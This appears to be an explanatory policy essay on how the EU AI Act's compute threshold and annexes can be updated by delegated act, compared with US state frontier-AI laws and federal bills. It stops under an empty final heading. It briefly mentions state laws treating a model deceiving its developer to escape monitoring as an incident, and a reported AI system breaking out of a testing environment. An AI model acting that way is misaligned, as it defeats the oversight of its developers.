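# How the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI rules can be updated, compared with proposed US federal law

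## The EU and US rules at issue, and how they can go out of date

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems used for particular purposes, such as hiring or medicine. Chapter V, a late addition, covers the large models on which companies build such systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, and the text went out of date before it became law. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators then scrambled to add rules for generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

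The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU rules. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable models, usually called frontier models, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would replace those laws with a single national standard. EU and US legislators both have to write rules for a technology that changes within months, using procedures that often take years.

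### Models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model is, roughly, the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Claude. The same model can translate a contract, summarise a medical paper and write software, and other firms can build it into their own products. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces on its *Article 51* page, requires a model to show "significant generality" and to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

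Developers train such a model by running large quantities of text and other data through a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the network's outputs. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. The most important number in the AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations every second would need about four months to do that many. The figure is a total, not a speed, although some writers, including CSIS, expand the abbreviation as operations "per second".

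Legislators care about what a model can do. They like compute as a proxy for this because a developer can count it, even before training ends, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

### Two tiers of duty in the EU

The lower tier of duties applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, from its online edition of the Act, lists four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightholders'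 opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model openly, with its weights, under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

CSIS says this lower tier starts at 10^23 FLOP. That number comes from Commission guidelines, and the Act's definition doesn't include one.

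The Act's upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". The Act uses the term for risks that are specific to the most capable models, could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread widely through the products built on a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (the systemic-risk presumption).

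A provider in the upper tier keeps all its earlier duties and takes on four more, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
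- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The provider must also notify the European Commission that it has such a model, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Companies' duties increase sharply at the threshold between the tiers, from mostly describing the model to looking for dangers in it and addressing them. Much of the argument about updating the Act therefore concerns this numerical threshold.

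### The layers of the EU rules

The duties just described are in the Act's articles, which are binding and fairly general. The annexes are also binding and add detail. Annexes XI and XII list what the two sets of documentation must contain, and Annex XIII gives the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they explain how it interprets the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines cover, for example, who counts as the provider when several parties develop a model together, and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

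The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on an approved code to show that they comply, until the European standards bodies produce a formal standard. A provider that stays outside the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The four upper-tier duties are broad and give no specific compliance measures, so the Code supplies much of the detail. For example, Article 55 does not require providers to bring in outside evaluators, but CSIS reports that the Code does, except where the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider cannot find qualified experts. Companies objected during the drafting that this requirement went beyond the Act.

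Three kinds of legal act can change or complete the binding layers:

- Through ordinary legislation, the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments amend the Act on a proposal from the Commission, as they did with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).
- Through a delegated act, the Commission itself changes or supplements non-essential parts of the Act, including the 10^25 figure, unless Parliament or Council objects.
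- Through an implementing act, the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying the Act without touching its wording; Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of a new mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where a sector's own law already contains equivalent ones.

### Three state laws and no federal one

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier models are state laws, and as of December 2026 only California's is in effect. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed the amendment that finalized it. The act applies from 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator may write rules under it, according to the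 law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It also applies from 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The three laws are very similar. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) explains that all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined this group by compute but adopted California's revenue test in the March amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.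 Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. Developers must also release a transparency report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as the law's significant step beyond the other two.

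Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws together "essentially a national framework". That seems fair, since a developer of this size can hardly avoid all three states. The federal government has offered only voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order invites companies to give the government access to models before release. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

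Congress is considering several proposals. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (listed as H.R. 9925 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A group of senators was negotiating its own bill in September but had not published any text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on the talks. All three proposals would override state law to some degree.

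### Why displacing state law raises the stakes

Lawyers call this kind of override preemption, and it usually blocks future state laws as well as existing ones. An earlier proposal, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, would have blocked both, whatever their content and whether or not they conflicted with federal law (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The June 2026 draft is much narrower. It covers only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and its preemption expires after three years. But it would still stop states from "establishing" such laws, as well as from keeping or enforcing them.

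So far, the states have updated their frontier AI rules themselves. California's SB 53 was the first of these state laws to cover loss of control over an AI system, and New York and Illinois then covered it too. California's legislature removed mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's did the same with the RAISE Act. Illinois enacted an audit requirement less than a year after California's governor signed SB 53. None of these changes needed federal approval. If a federal statute barred states from regulating this area, a mistake in it would remain until Congress corrected it or an agency did so using whatever power Congress had given it. Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law.

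Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that fifty legislatures can produce fifty definitions. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors propose one national standard to replace this patchwork in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). States also sometimes write bad rules. An early version of New York's RAISE Act singled out "distilled" models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. CSIS links that clause to the alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, and notes that it would have missed small, powerful models made by any other technique. New York dropped the clause. Still, the three enacted state laws are similar, and for frontier models at least, they so far differ mostly in audits, deadlines and penalties. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues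 that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### Wrong models, wrong measures, missing risks

"Out of date" can mean several things, and the repair differs for each.

A rule based on a compute threshold may come to cover the wrong models. If developers move on to much larger training runs and models just over the threshold prove harmless, the rule burdens companies needlessly. If better techniques let a small model do what only a huge one could do before, the rule misses it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave this second concern as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill, in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The choice of threshold also greatly affects how many models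 a rule covers at any one time. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU presumption would cover all of them, while the American definition would cover only the top three. Both counts are probably too low, since developers often do not publish their training compute.

A rule can also cover the right models but require the wrong measures. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined contains that duty. Requirements for outside evaluation have been added to and removed from drafts in both the EU and the US. General wording goes out of date more slowly. "State of the art" testing in Article 55 means whatever the state of the art is in a given year, whereas a list of required documents,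 like the one in Annex XI, is fixed on the day legislators adopt it. But somebody else has to decide what general wording means, which is why the Code of Practice came to matter so much. Moving a compute threshold changes how many companies have to follow outdated requirements but doesn't update the requirements themselves.

Finally, a rule may miss a new kind of risk. The American state laws are more likely to do this than the AI Act, because they define catastrophic risk by particular dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and by a minimum harm of around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion could do great damage without meeting that definition. The EU definition of systemic risk is open-ended, and the Code of Practice explicitly covers manipulation. A federal law could also omit risks that the state laws already cover. The state laws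 count it as a safety incident when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the June draft in Congress does not include that case.

A single event can expose all of these weaknesses at once. When Representative Erin Houchin backed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, she cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. If the model in such a case has not been released, two provisions of the AI Act are relevant. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research before release, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from development. The negotiators of 2023 probably had little reason to ask how well these provisions fit together.

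The EU rules are also new, which limits how much anyone can conclude about how they have aged. Under Article 113 of the Act, the general-purpose AI duties began to apply a year before the Commission could fine model providers. By early December 2026, the duties had applied for sixteen months and the fining power for four.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
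| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement of those duties begins, including fines |

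## How the Commission can change the threshold and the annexes by delegated act

In the AI Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, legislators called 10^25 FLOP an "initial threshold" and said it should be adjusted as technology and industry change. They let the Commission adjust the threshold, and make a few other changes, by delegated act so that each update would not require a new law. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act.

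Four provisions in Chapter V grant this kind of power.

| Provision | What the Commission can change | Trigger | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | The 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators used alongside it | The Commission must act "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art | Up or down |
| Article 52(4) | Annex XIII, the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk | None | Wider or narrower |
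| Article 53(5) | Methods for measuring and calculating what providers document, especially compute and energy use | None, but the aim must be comparable and verifiable documentation | Adds detail only |
| Article 53(6) | Annexes XI and XII, the contents of the required documentation | "Evolving technological developments" | More items or fewer |

With these powers the Commission can move models into or out of the upper tier and change what providers have to document about their models, but it can't change what they have to do about the risks.

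### The threshold

Article 51(3) is the most important of the four provisions. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, which still has the 10^25 threshold, it says the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary". The other three provisions say the Commission "is empowered" to act, which leaves it free not to. Updating the threshold is therefore a legal duty, as Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* points out. But the Commission judges when an update is necessary, and Article 51(3) sets no deadline for checking.

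A duty is much easier to enforce when it has a deadline. The EU's 2012 law on biocides required the Commission to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission. A government that sued over Article 51(3) would first have to convince the judges that the threshold no longer reflected the state of the art. EU courts usually give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions, so the case would probably be hard to win.

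Article 51(3) allows the Commission to raise or lower the threshold, without favouring either. In 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described pressure in both directions to Pinsent Masons. He said developers had probably trained large numbers of models with more compute than the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less, which is a reason to lower it.

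The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, mentions introducing additional thresholds as well as adjusting the existing one. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators, so it could in principle add a capability test alongside the compute threshold. Under Recital 111, any such measure should strongly predict how general and capable a model is and the systemic risk it poses, and it may take account of how many people will use the model. The limits of this power are unclear. The Commission may amend the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" of Article 51, but paragraph 1 contains no number, only the general test of "high impact capabilities". Redefining that test by delegated act would be legally risky, and so would abolishing the compute threshold outright, since the Commission's power is to "amend"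 and "supplement".

Changing the number would also have a limited effect, because the threshold only creates a presumption. Suppose the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to belong in the upper tier, but it would still belong there if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, and the Commission could still designate it individually. The burden of proof, however, would move from the provider to the Commission. At present, the provider of such a model has to notify the Commission and, if it disagrees with the classification, argue against it. After the change, the Commission would have to show that the model belongs in the upper tier.

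Lowering the threshold would have a more immediate effect. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for the upper tier. Models already on the market could exceed the new threshold on the day it took effect, unless the delegated act gave their providers more time.

### Designation criteria and documentation

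Prighter's *Annex XIII* page lists the criteria for designating an individual model. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results and numbers of users. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend the annex, so it could change that number without changing the 10^25 compute threshold.

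Article 52(4) allows the Commission to amend the annex by "specifying and updating" the criteria. This clearly allows it to make a vague criterion precise. For example, the Commission could specify that a model's autonomy should be assessed by how long the model can work without supervision. Deleting a criterion altogether is harder to describe as an update, though the Commission could probably replace one that was no longer informative.

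The power in Article 53(5) is narrower and more technical. It lets the Commission set a binding method for calculating figures that Annex XI requires providers to document, such as the compute used for training and the energy consumed, so that authorities can compare and check them. Without a common method, two companies can calculate these totals differently. One may include the compute used to generate artificial training data, for instance, while the other leaves it out. The method would formally apply only to documentation, but it would probably also determine how companies count compute towards the 10^25 threshold, because a provider would struggle to justify reporting one total in its documentation and a different one under Article 51. A change to the method could then move a borderline model across the threshold without changing the threshold itself.

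Article 53(6) lets the Commission add to or shorten the documentation lists in Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the Annex XI list includes the tasks a model is meant to perform, its acceptable use policies, its release date, its architecture and the format of its inputs and outputs. For models in the upper tier, it also includes how the provider evaluated the model and, where applicable, what adversarial testing it arranged. Annex XII covers the information that providers pass on to companies building on their models.

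The European Commission cannot leave updating the threshold to the drafters of the Code of Practice. In its questions and answers, the Commission excludes the classification criteria and thresholds from the Code and assigns them to other instruments, such as delegated acts.

### What only Parliament and Council can change

All four powers rest on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 173 Delegation of powers to the Commission* confirms. Under Article 290, legislators may let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. They must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power in that law.

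The Treaty doesn't define "essential". Parliament said in a resolution that legislators themselves decide which parts of a law are non-essential, according to a summary by Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. But in a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that courts can review that decision, and that legislators must make the political choices themselves.

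The 10^25 threshold is probably not an essential element of the Act, although one could argue that it is, since it largely determines which companies bear the heaviest duties in Chapter V. The legislators made the political choice when they decided that models with high-impact capabilities should carry extra duties. They treated compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability (Recital 111), so the Commission is improving that approximation when it changes the number.

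The same reasoning limits the Commission's grounds for changing the threshold. Article 51(3) permits amendments that keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and reducing the burden on companies isn't sufficient grounds on its own. Pinsent Masons observed in 2025 that a higher threshold would fit well with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's promise to "cut red tape" in AI. But if the Commission wanted to raise the threshold for competitiveness, it would still have to show that models just above 10^25 no longer had capabilities near the frontier. If it couldn't, a member state or Parliament could ask the Court to annul the act.

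Only ordinary legislation can add, remove or rewrite a provider's duties under Articles 53 and 55, or change the definition of a general-purpose AI model, the exemption for openly released models or the maximum fines. For example, the Commission could use a delegated act to amend Annex XI so that every upper-tier provider had to state whether independent experts had tested its model and, if so, how, but it could not use one to make providers hire those experts. A documentation requirement can embarrass a company into arranging such tests, but it is much weaker than a duty to arrange them.

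Ordinary legislation is usually slow. It took an average of 20 months from Commission proposal to signature in the 2019–2024 term, or 24 months excluding urgent procedures, according to a European Parliament activity report. Urgent procedures took an average of 1.7 months, so the institutions can move quickly when they agree that they must.

### From draft to binding law

Article 97 sets out the procedure for all of the Act's delegated powers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026 but left the four powers over general-purpose AI the same in substance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* page prints the old and new wording side by side. The amendment mainly added two powers to the list, including one covering the new mechanism for sectors whose own law already has equivalent requirements. The adopted text uses delegated acts for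 that mechanism, although Orrick has described it as a matter for implementing acts.

The Commission first prepares a draft. Article 97 requires it to consult experts from every member state, who advise but do not vote, in line with a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions. Under Recital 111, the AI Office should also talk to scientists, industry and civil society before the Commission changes the threshold. The Commission normally publishes its drafts for four weeks of public comment as well. For a recent act on carbon-allowance auctions, it accepted feedback from 8 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, and 33 organisations responded. It discussed their comments with its expert group on 22 January, a little over six weeks after the feedback period opened. No rule limits how long the Commission may spend on the analysis beforehand, which is likely to be the longest stage for a contested threshold.

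Once the Commission has adopted the act, it must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time. They then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either institution can stop the act by objecting. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, so absences and abstentions count in the Commission's favour. The Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Neither can amend the text, so if the Commission put a higher compute threshold and a new capability benchmark into one act, opponents of the threshold could block it only by rejecting the benchmark as well.

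Parliament and Council can also end the objection period early by telling the Commission that they will not object. In Parliament, a committee recommends this, and the full Parliament approves it without a vote if no political group or large enough number of members objects within 24 hours, according to the European Parliament's record of 22 April 2024. During its 2019–2024 term, Parliament cleared 36 delegated acts before the objection period ended. According to its activity report, the procedure is cumbersome, and the Commission often needed it only because it had adopted its acts late.

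Suppose the Commission adopts a new threshold on 1 March 2027 and notifies the Parliament and the Council the same day. The table shows when the scrutiny period would end, alongside the shorter period for delegated acts under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

| What Parliament and Council do | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Both declare early that they will not object | When the second declaration arrives, possibly still in March | The same |
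| Neither reacts | 1 June 2027 | 1 May 2027 |
| Either asks for more time, and neither then objects | 1 September 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

The Commission then publishes the act in the EU's Official Journal. The act enters into force on the date it specifies, or 20 days after publication if it specifies no date.

The European Parliament and Council wrote the objection periods for machinery and AI into the same amending law in July 2026, and they kept the longer one for AI, although AI changes faster. Some EU laws have an urgency procedure, under which a delegated act applies at once and Parliament and Council can object afterwards. Article 97 of the AI Act has no such procedure. If a new training method suddenly made the threshold useless, the Commission would have to wait at least three months unless it persuaded both institutions to agree early not to object.

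A threshold change would take roughly five to eight months from published draft to binding law, including about two months for public comment and expert meetings. Ordinary legislation takes far longer on average.

### How long the powers last

Parliament and Council granted the Commission the four powers for five years from 1 August 2024, so the first period ends at the end of July 2029. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months earlier, by around the end of October 2028. The powers renew automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the current period ends, which for the first renewal means by around the end of April 2029.

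Tacit renewal is a fairly weak check. In 2010, when the institutions were still working out how to use delegated acts, Parliament suggested that the Commission should have to expressly request the renewal of a time-limited power, according to Parltrack's summary of the resolution. Under Article 97, the Commission only has to produce a report, and nobody has to vote. But letting the powers expire in 2029 would also do harm, because the threshold, which the legislators described as "initial", could then change only through a new law. In its 2028 report, the Commission will at least have to account for its use of the threshold power, including any decision not to use it.

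Parliament or the Council can also revoke a delegated power at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published, or later if the decision says so, and leaves existing delegated acts in force. If the Commission had already raised the threshold, revocation would not restore the old one. It would make the new threshold harder to change, since only ordinary legislation could do so.

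### How often Parliament and Council object

Parliament rarely objects to delegated acts. It received 1,713 of them over three terms (166 in 2009–2014, 646 in 2014–2019 and 901 in 2019–2024). Between December 2009, when the current Treaty rules took effect, and the end of the 2019–2024 term, it objected to 16, or slightly under 1%. In that last term it also voted down 15 proposed objections. LSE's *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (2016) found that legislators were writing veto rights into more and more EU laws, but that Parliament and Council hardly ever used them. Between 2006 and 2016 Parliament vetoed five delegated acts and eight measures under an older procedure, which the article puts at less than 0.8% of the files it received.

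These averages probably understate the risk to a new AI threshold. Most delegated acts concern things like farm payments or technical standards for banks, and few members of Parliament have strong opinions about them. The acts Parliament objects to tend to be political. In 2024 it rejected a new definition of engineered nanomaterials in food by 388 votes to 188 (HowTheyVote.eu, *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)*, 2024). On 8 July 2026 it rejected a plan for phasing down certain biofuels, almost three months after the Commission had adopted it (European Parliament, *Objection to a delegated act*, 2026). The vote was 388 to 248, according to Parliament's summary.

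The closest recent vote concerned labels on fruit and vegetables from Western Sahara. The cover note to the European Commission's delegated regulation of 16 October 2025 shows that the Council received the rules the day the Commission adopted them. On 26 November, 359 members of Parliament voted to object and 188 voted against objecting. The objection failed because it needed 360 votes, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not reject European Commission proposal on labelling*. A delegated act can therefore become law even when nearly twice as many members oppose it as support it.

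Members of Parliament who want stricter AI rules would have reason to oppose raising the AI threshold, and governments worried about European AI companies would have reason to oppose lowering it. The majority rules would still favour the Commission. The Commission also has months of expert meetings to find out what Parliament and Council will accept, and it can soften a draft before any vote. Parliament and Council can therefore influence a draft in ways that veto counts don't measure.

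### A threshold that follows a formula

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has a similar threshold but a very different rule for updating it. Under Article 33, its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. That number was about 10% of the EU's population when legislators chose it.

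The Commission must adjust the user threshold by delegated act if the EU's population grows or shrinks by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The new threshold must equal 10% of the population at that time, rounded to the nearest million. The EU had about 447 million inhabitants in 2020, so the Commission would have to act if the population reached roughly 470 million or fell to roughly 425 million. At 470 million, the threshold would become 47 million users. The population was about 450 million in 2025, so the threshold may well stay the same for years.

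This leaves the Commission almost nothing to decide, because the law fixes the timing, direction and size of the change. Anyone with the official population figures can check whether the Commission has complied. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission decides all three, which makes the power more flexible but also much easier to leave unused.

Legislators could hardly have copied the platform formula into the AI Act, however. The EU counts its inhabitants every year, but nobody publishes an official figure for the state of the art in AI. Legislators could have set the threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run, but the legal line would then depend on outside estimates. A formula also works only as long as the thing it counts stays relevant. The platform rule keeps the threshold at a tenth of the population even if a tenth is no longer the right share,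 or user numbers are no longer a good guide to a platform's influence. With AI, the doubts are largely about whether compute is the right thing to count.

EU financial law offers a compromise, a trigger that requires the regulator to review a threshold but leaves the outcome open. Companies that trade enough derivatives have to settle them through a central clearing house. The European Commission adopted changes to both the thresholds for this duty and the mechanisms that trigger their review in its delegated regulation of 14 July 2026. Article 51(3) could have included a similar trigger, for example a duty to reconsider the threshold whenever the number of models above it doubled.

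## What the compute threshold measures and which way it should move

Whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold is out of date depends on which models it is meant to identify. A threshold for the point at which a model becomes dangerous should fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. But if the aim is to identify the leading models, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. The AI Act's wording mostly supports the second reading, and outside experts who studied the question for the Commission in 2025 recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. Raising it would not help identify the dangerous models that a compute measure tends to miss.

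### Why legislators chose compute

Developers can estimate how much compute a model will take to train before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called training compute the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, partly because it correlates with both capabilities and risks. They wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, combine it with other measures, and update the threshold.

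*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines the EU threshold. It was written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position. Heim is also a co-author. The study estimates that developers can forecast a model's compute with high confidence a few days to two weeks before training starts, once they have committed the chips. Training then usually takes two to six months, so a regulator can learn about a large model well before anyone can use it.

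Models trained with more compute also tend to be better. Across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues chart, those trained with more compute tended to predict the next piece of text more accurately. But compute predicts a model's result on any one task less reliably than its average over many, so a regulator learns little from it about whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

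There are two ways to calculate the figure. The first uses the hardware:

C = N × H × T × U

Here N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed, T is the training time in seconds and U is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, typically 20% to 60%. The second uses the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it is trained on. Training takes about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how the weight should change, which gives the factor of six.

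Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of around 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, training would take about 67 days. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

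The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. That is accurate enough for most models, but not for those close to the threshold. A bigger weakness is that regulators depend on what companies tell them, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

### What compute misses

Better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls this algorithmic progress. As a result, the models that a fixed threshold covers become more capable over time, and so do the models just below it.

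Distillation lets a developer pass on abilities from a large model to a small one. Under the accounting rules that Erben and colleagues propose, the small model's total would include the compute the large model uses to assist with the training, but not the compute used to train the large model. They would also exclude the compute used to generate reusable artificial training data, although Recital 111 of the Act lists generating such data among the activities that count. This is sensible in practice, since it is hard to tell which model wrote a given dataset. But a small model could then get much of its ability from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and still have a total far below 10^25 FLOP.

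Developers can also use more compute when the model runs, by having it reason at length before answering or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute to answer. Ansari presents this as a possibility, not a measurement. The EU threshold does not count compute used after training. Erben and colleagues accept this because the threshold is aimed at developers, and they say downstream companies would be the ones to adopt such techniques. That reason seems weak, because developers such as OpenAI build long reasoning into the models they sell.

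A specialised model can be dangerous without being large. ESM3's developer trained it to design proteins, using 10^24 FLOP. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to be at least ten times lower to cover it, and when Epoch AI searched for biology models above that threshold in 2025, it found none. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3 individually, partly because of the unusual kind of data it takes in and produces. It is debatable, however, whether ESM3 is general enough to fall under Chapter V at all.

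### The arithmetic of drift

If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a capability that once took C operations to reach would take C/g^t after t years. With g = 3, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 10^25/27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, in 2026.

Published estimates of g vary a lot. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range from 1.8 to 5.3, so 3 is a reasonable middle value. The growth of the largest training runs is better established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts it at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The table applies these rates to the three years from early 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run at that time, for OpenAI's GPT-4, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

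| Quantity | Yearly change | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the same capability | Divided by 1.8 | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| | Divided by 3 | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| | Divided by 5.3 | 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| Compute of the largest training run | Multiplied by 4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| | Multiplied by 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| | Multiplied by 6 | 2 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^27 |

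At fivefold growth, the EU threshold has fallen from half the compute of the largest training run to 0.4% of it. At fourfold growth, it is still below 1%.

These are extrapolations. The largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold is 2% of that. But Grok 4 was not far off the fivefold trend, which implied roughly 8 × 10^26 when the model came out in July 2025. The gap between the trend and the largest estimate in 2026 may mostly reflect a lack of public estimates for newer models, because developers have been disclosing less about training.

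A threshold that marks a fixed level of capability has to fall by a factor of g every year. If the threshold marks the leading models instead, it has to rise as fast as the largest training run, and g roughly cancels out because a model at the threshold and the largest model can both use the latest algorithms. With the middle rates, the first threshold would have fallen to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by early 2026, and the second, kept at half of the largest run, would have risen to about 1.2 × 10^27. These differ by a factor of more than three thousand, so the Commission has to decide whether the threshold should mark a fixed level of capability or the leading models before it chooses a new number.

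### What the Act's wording supports

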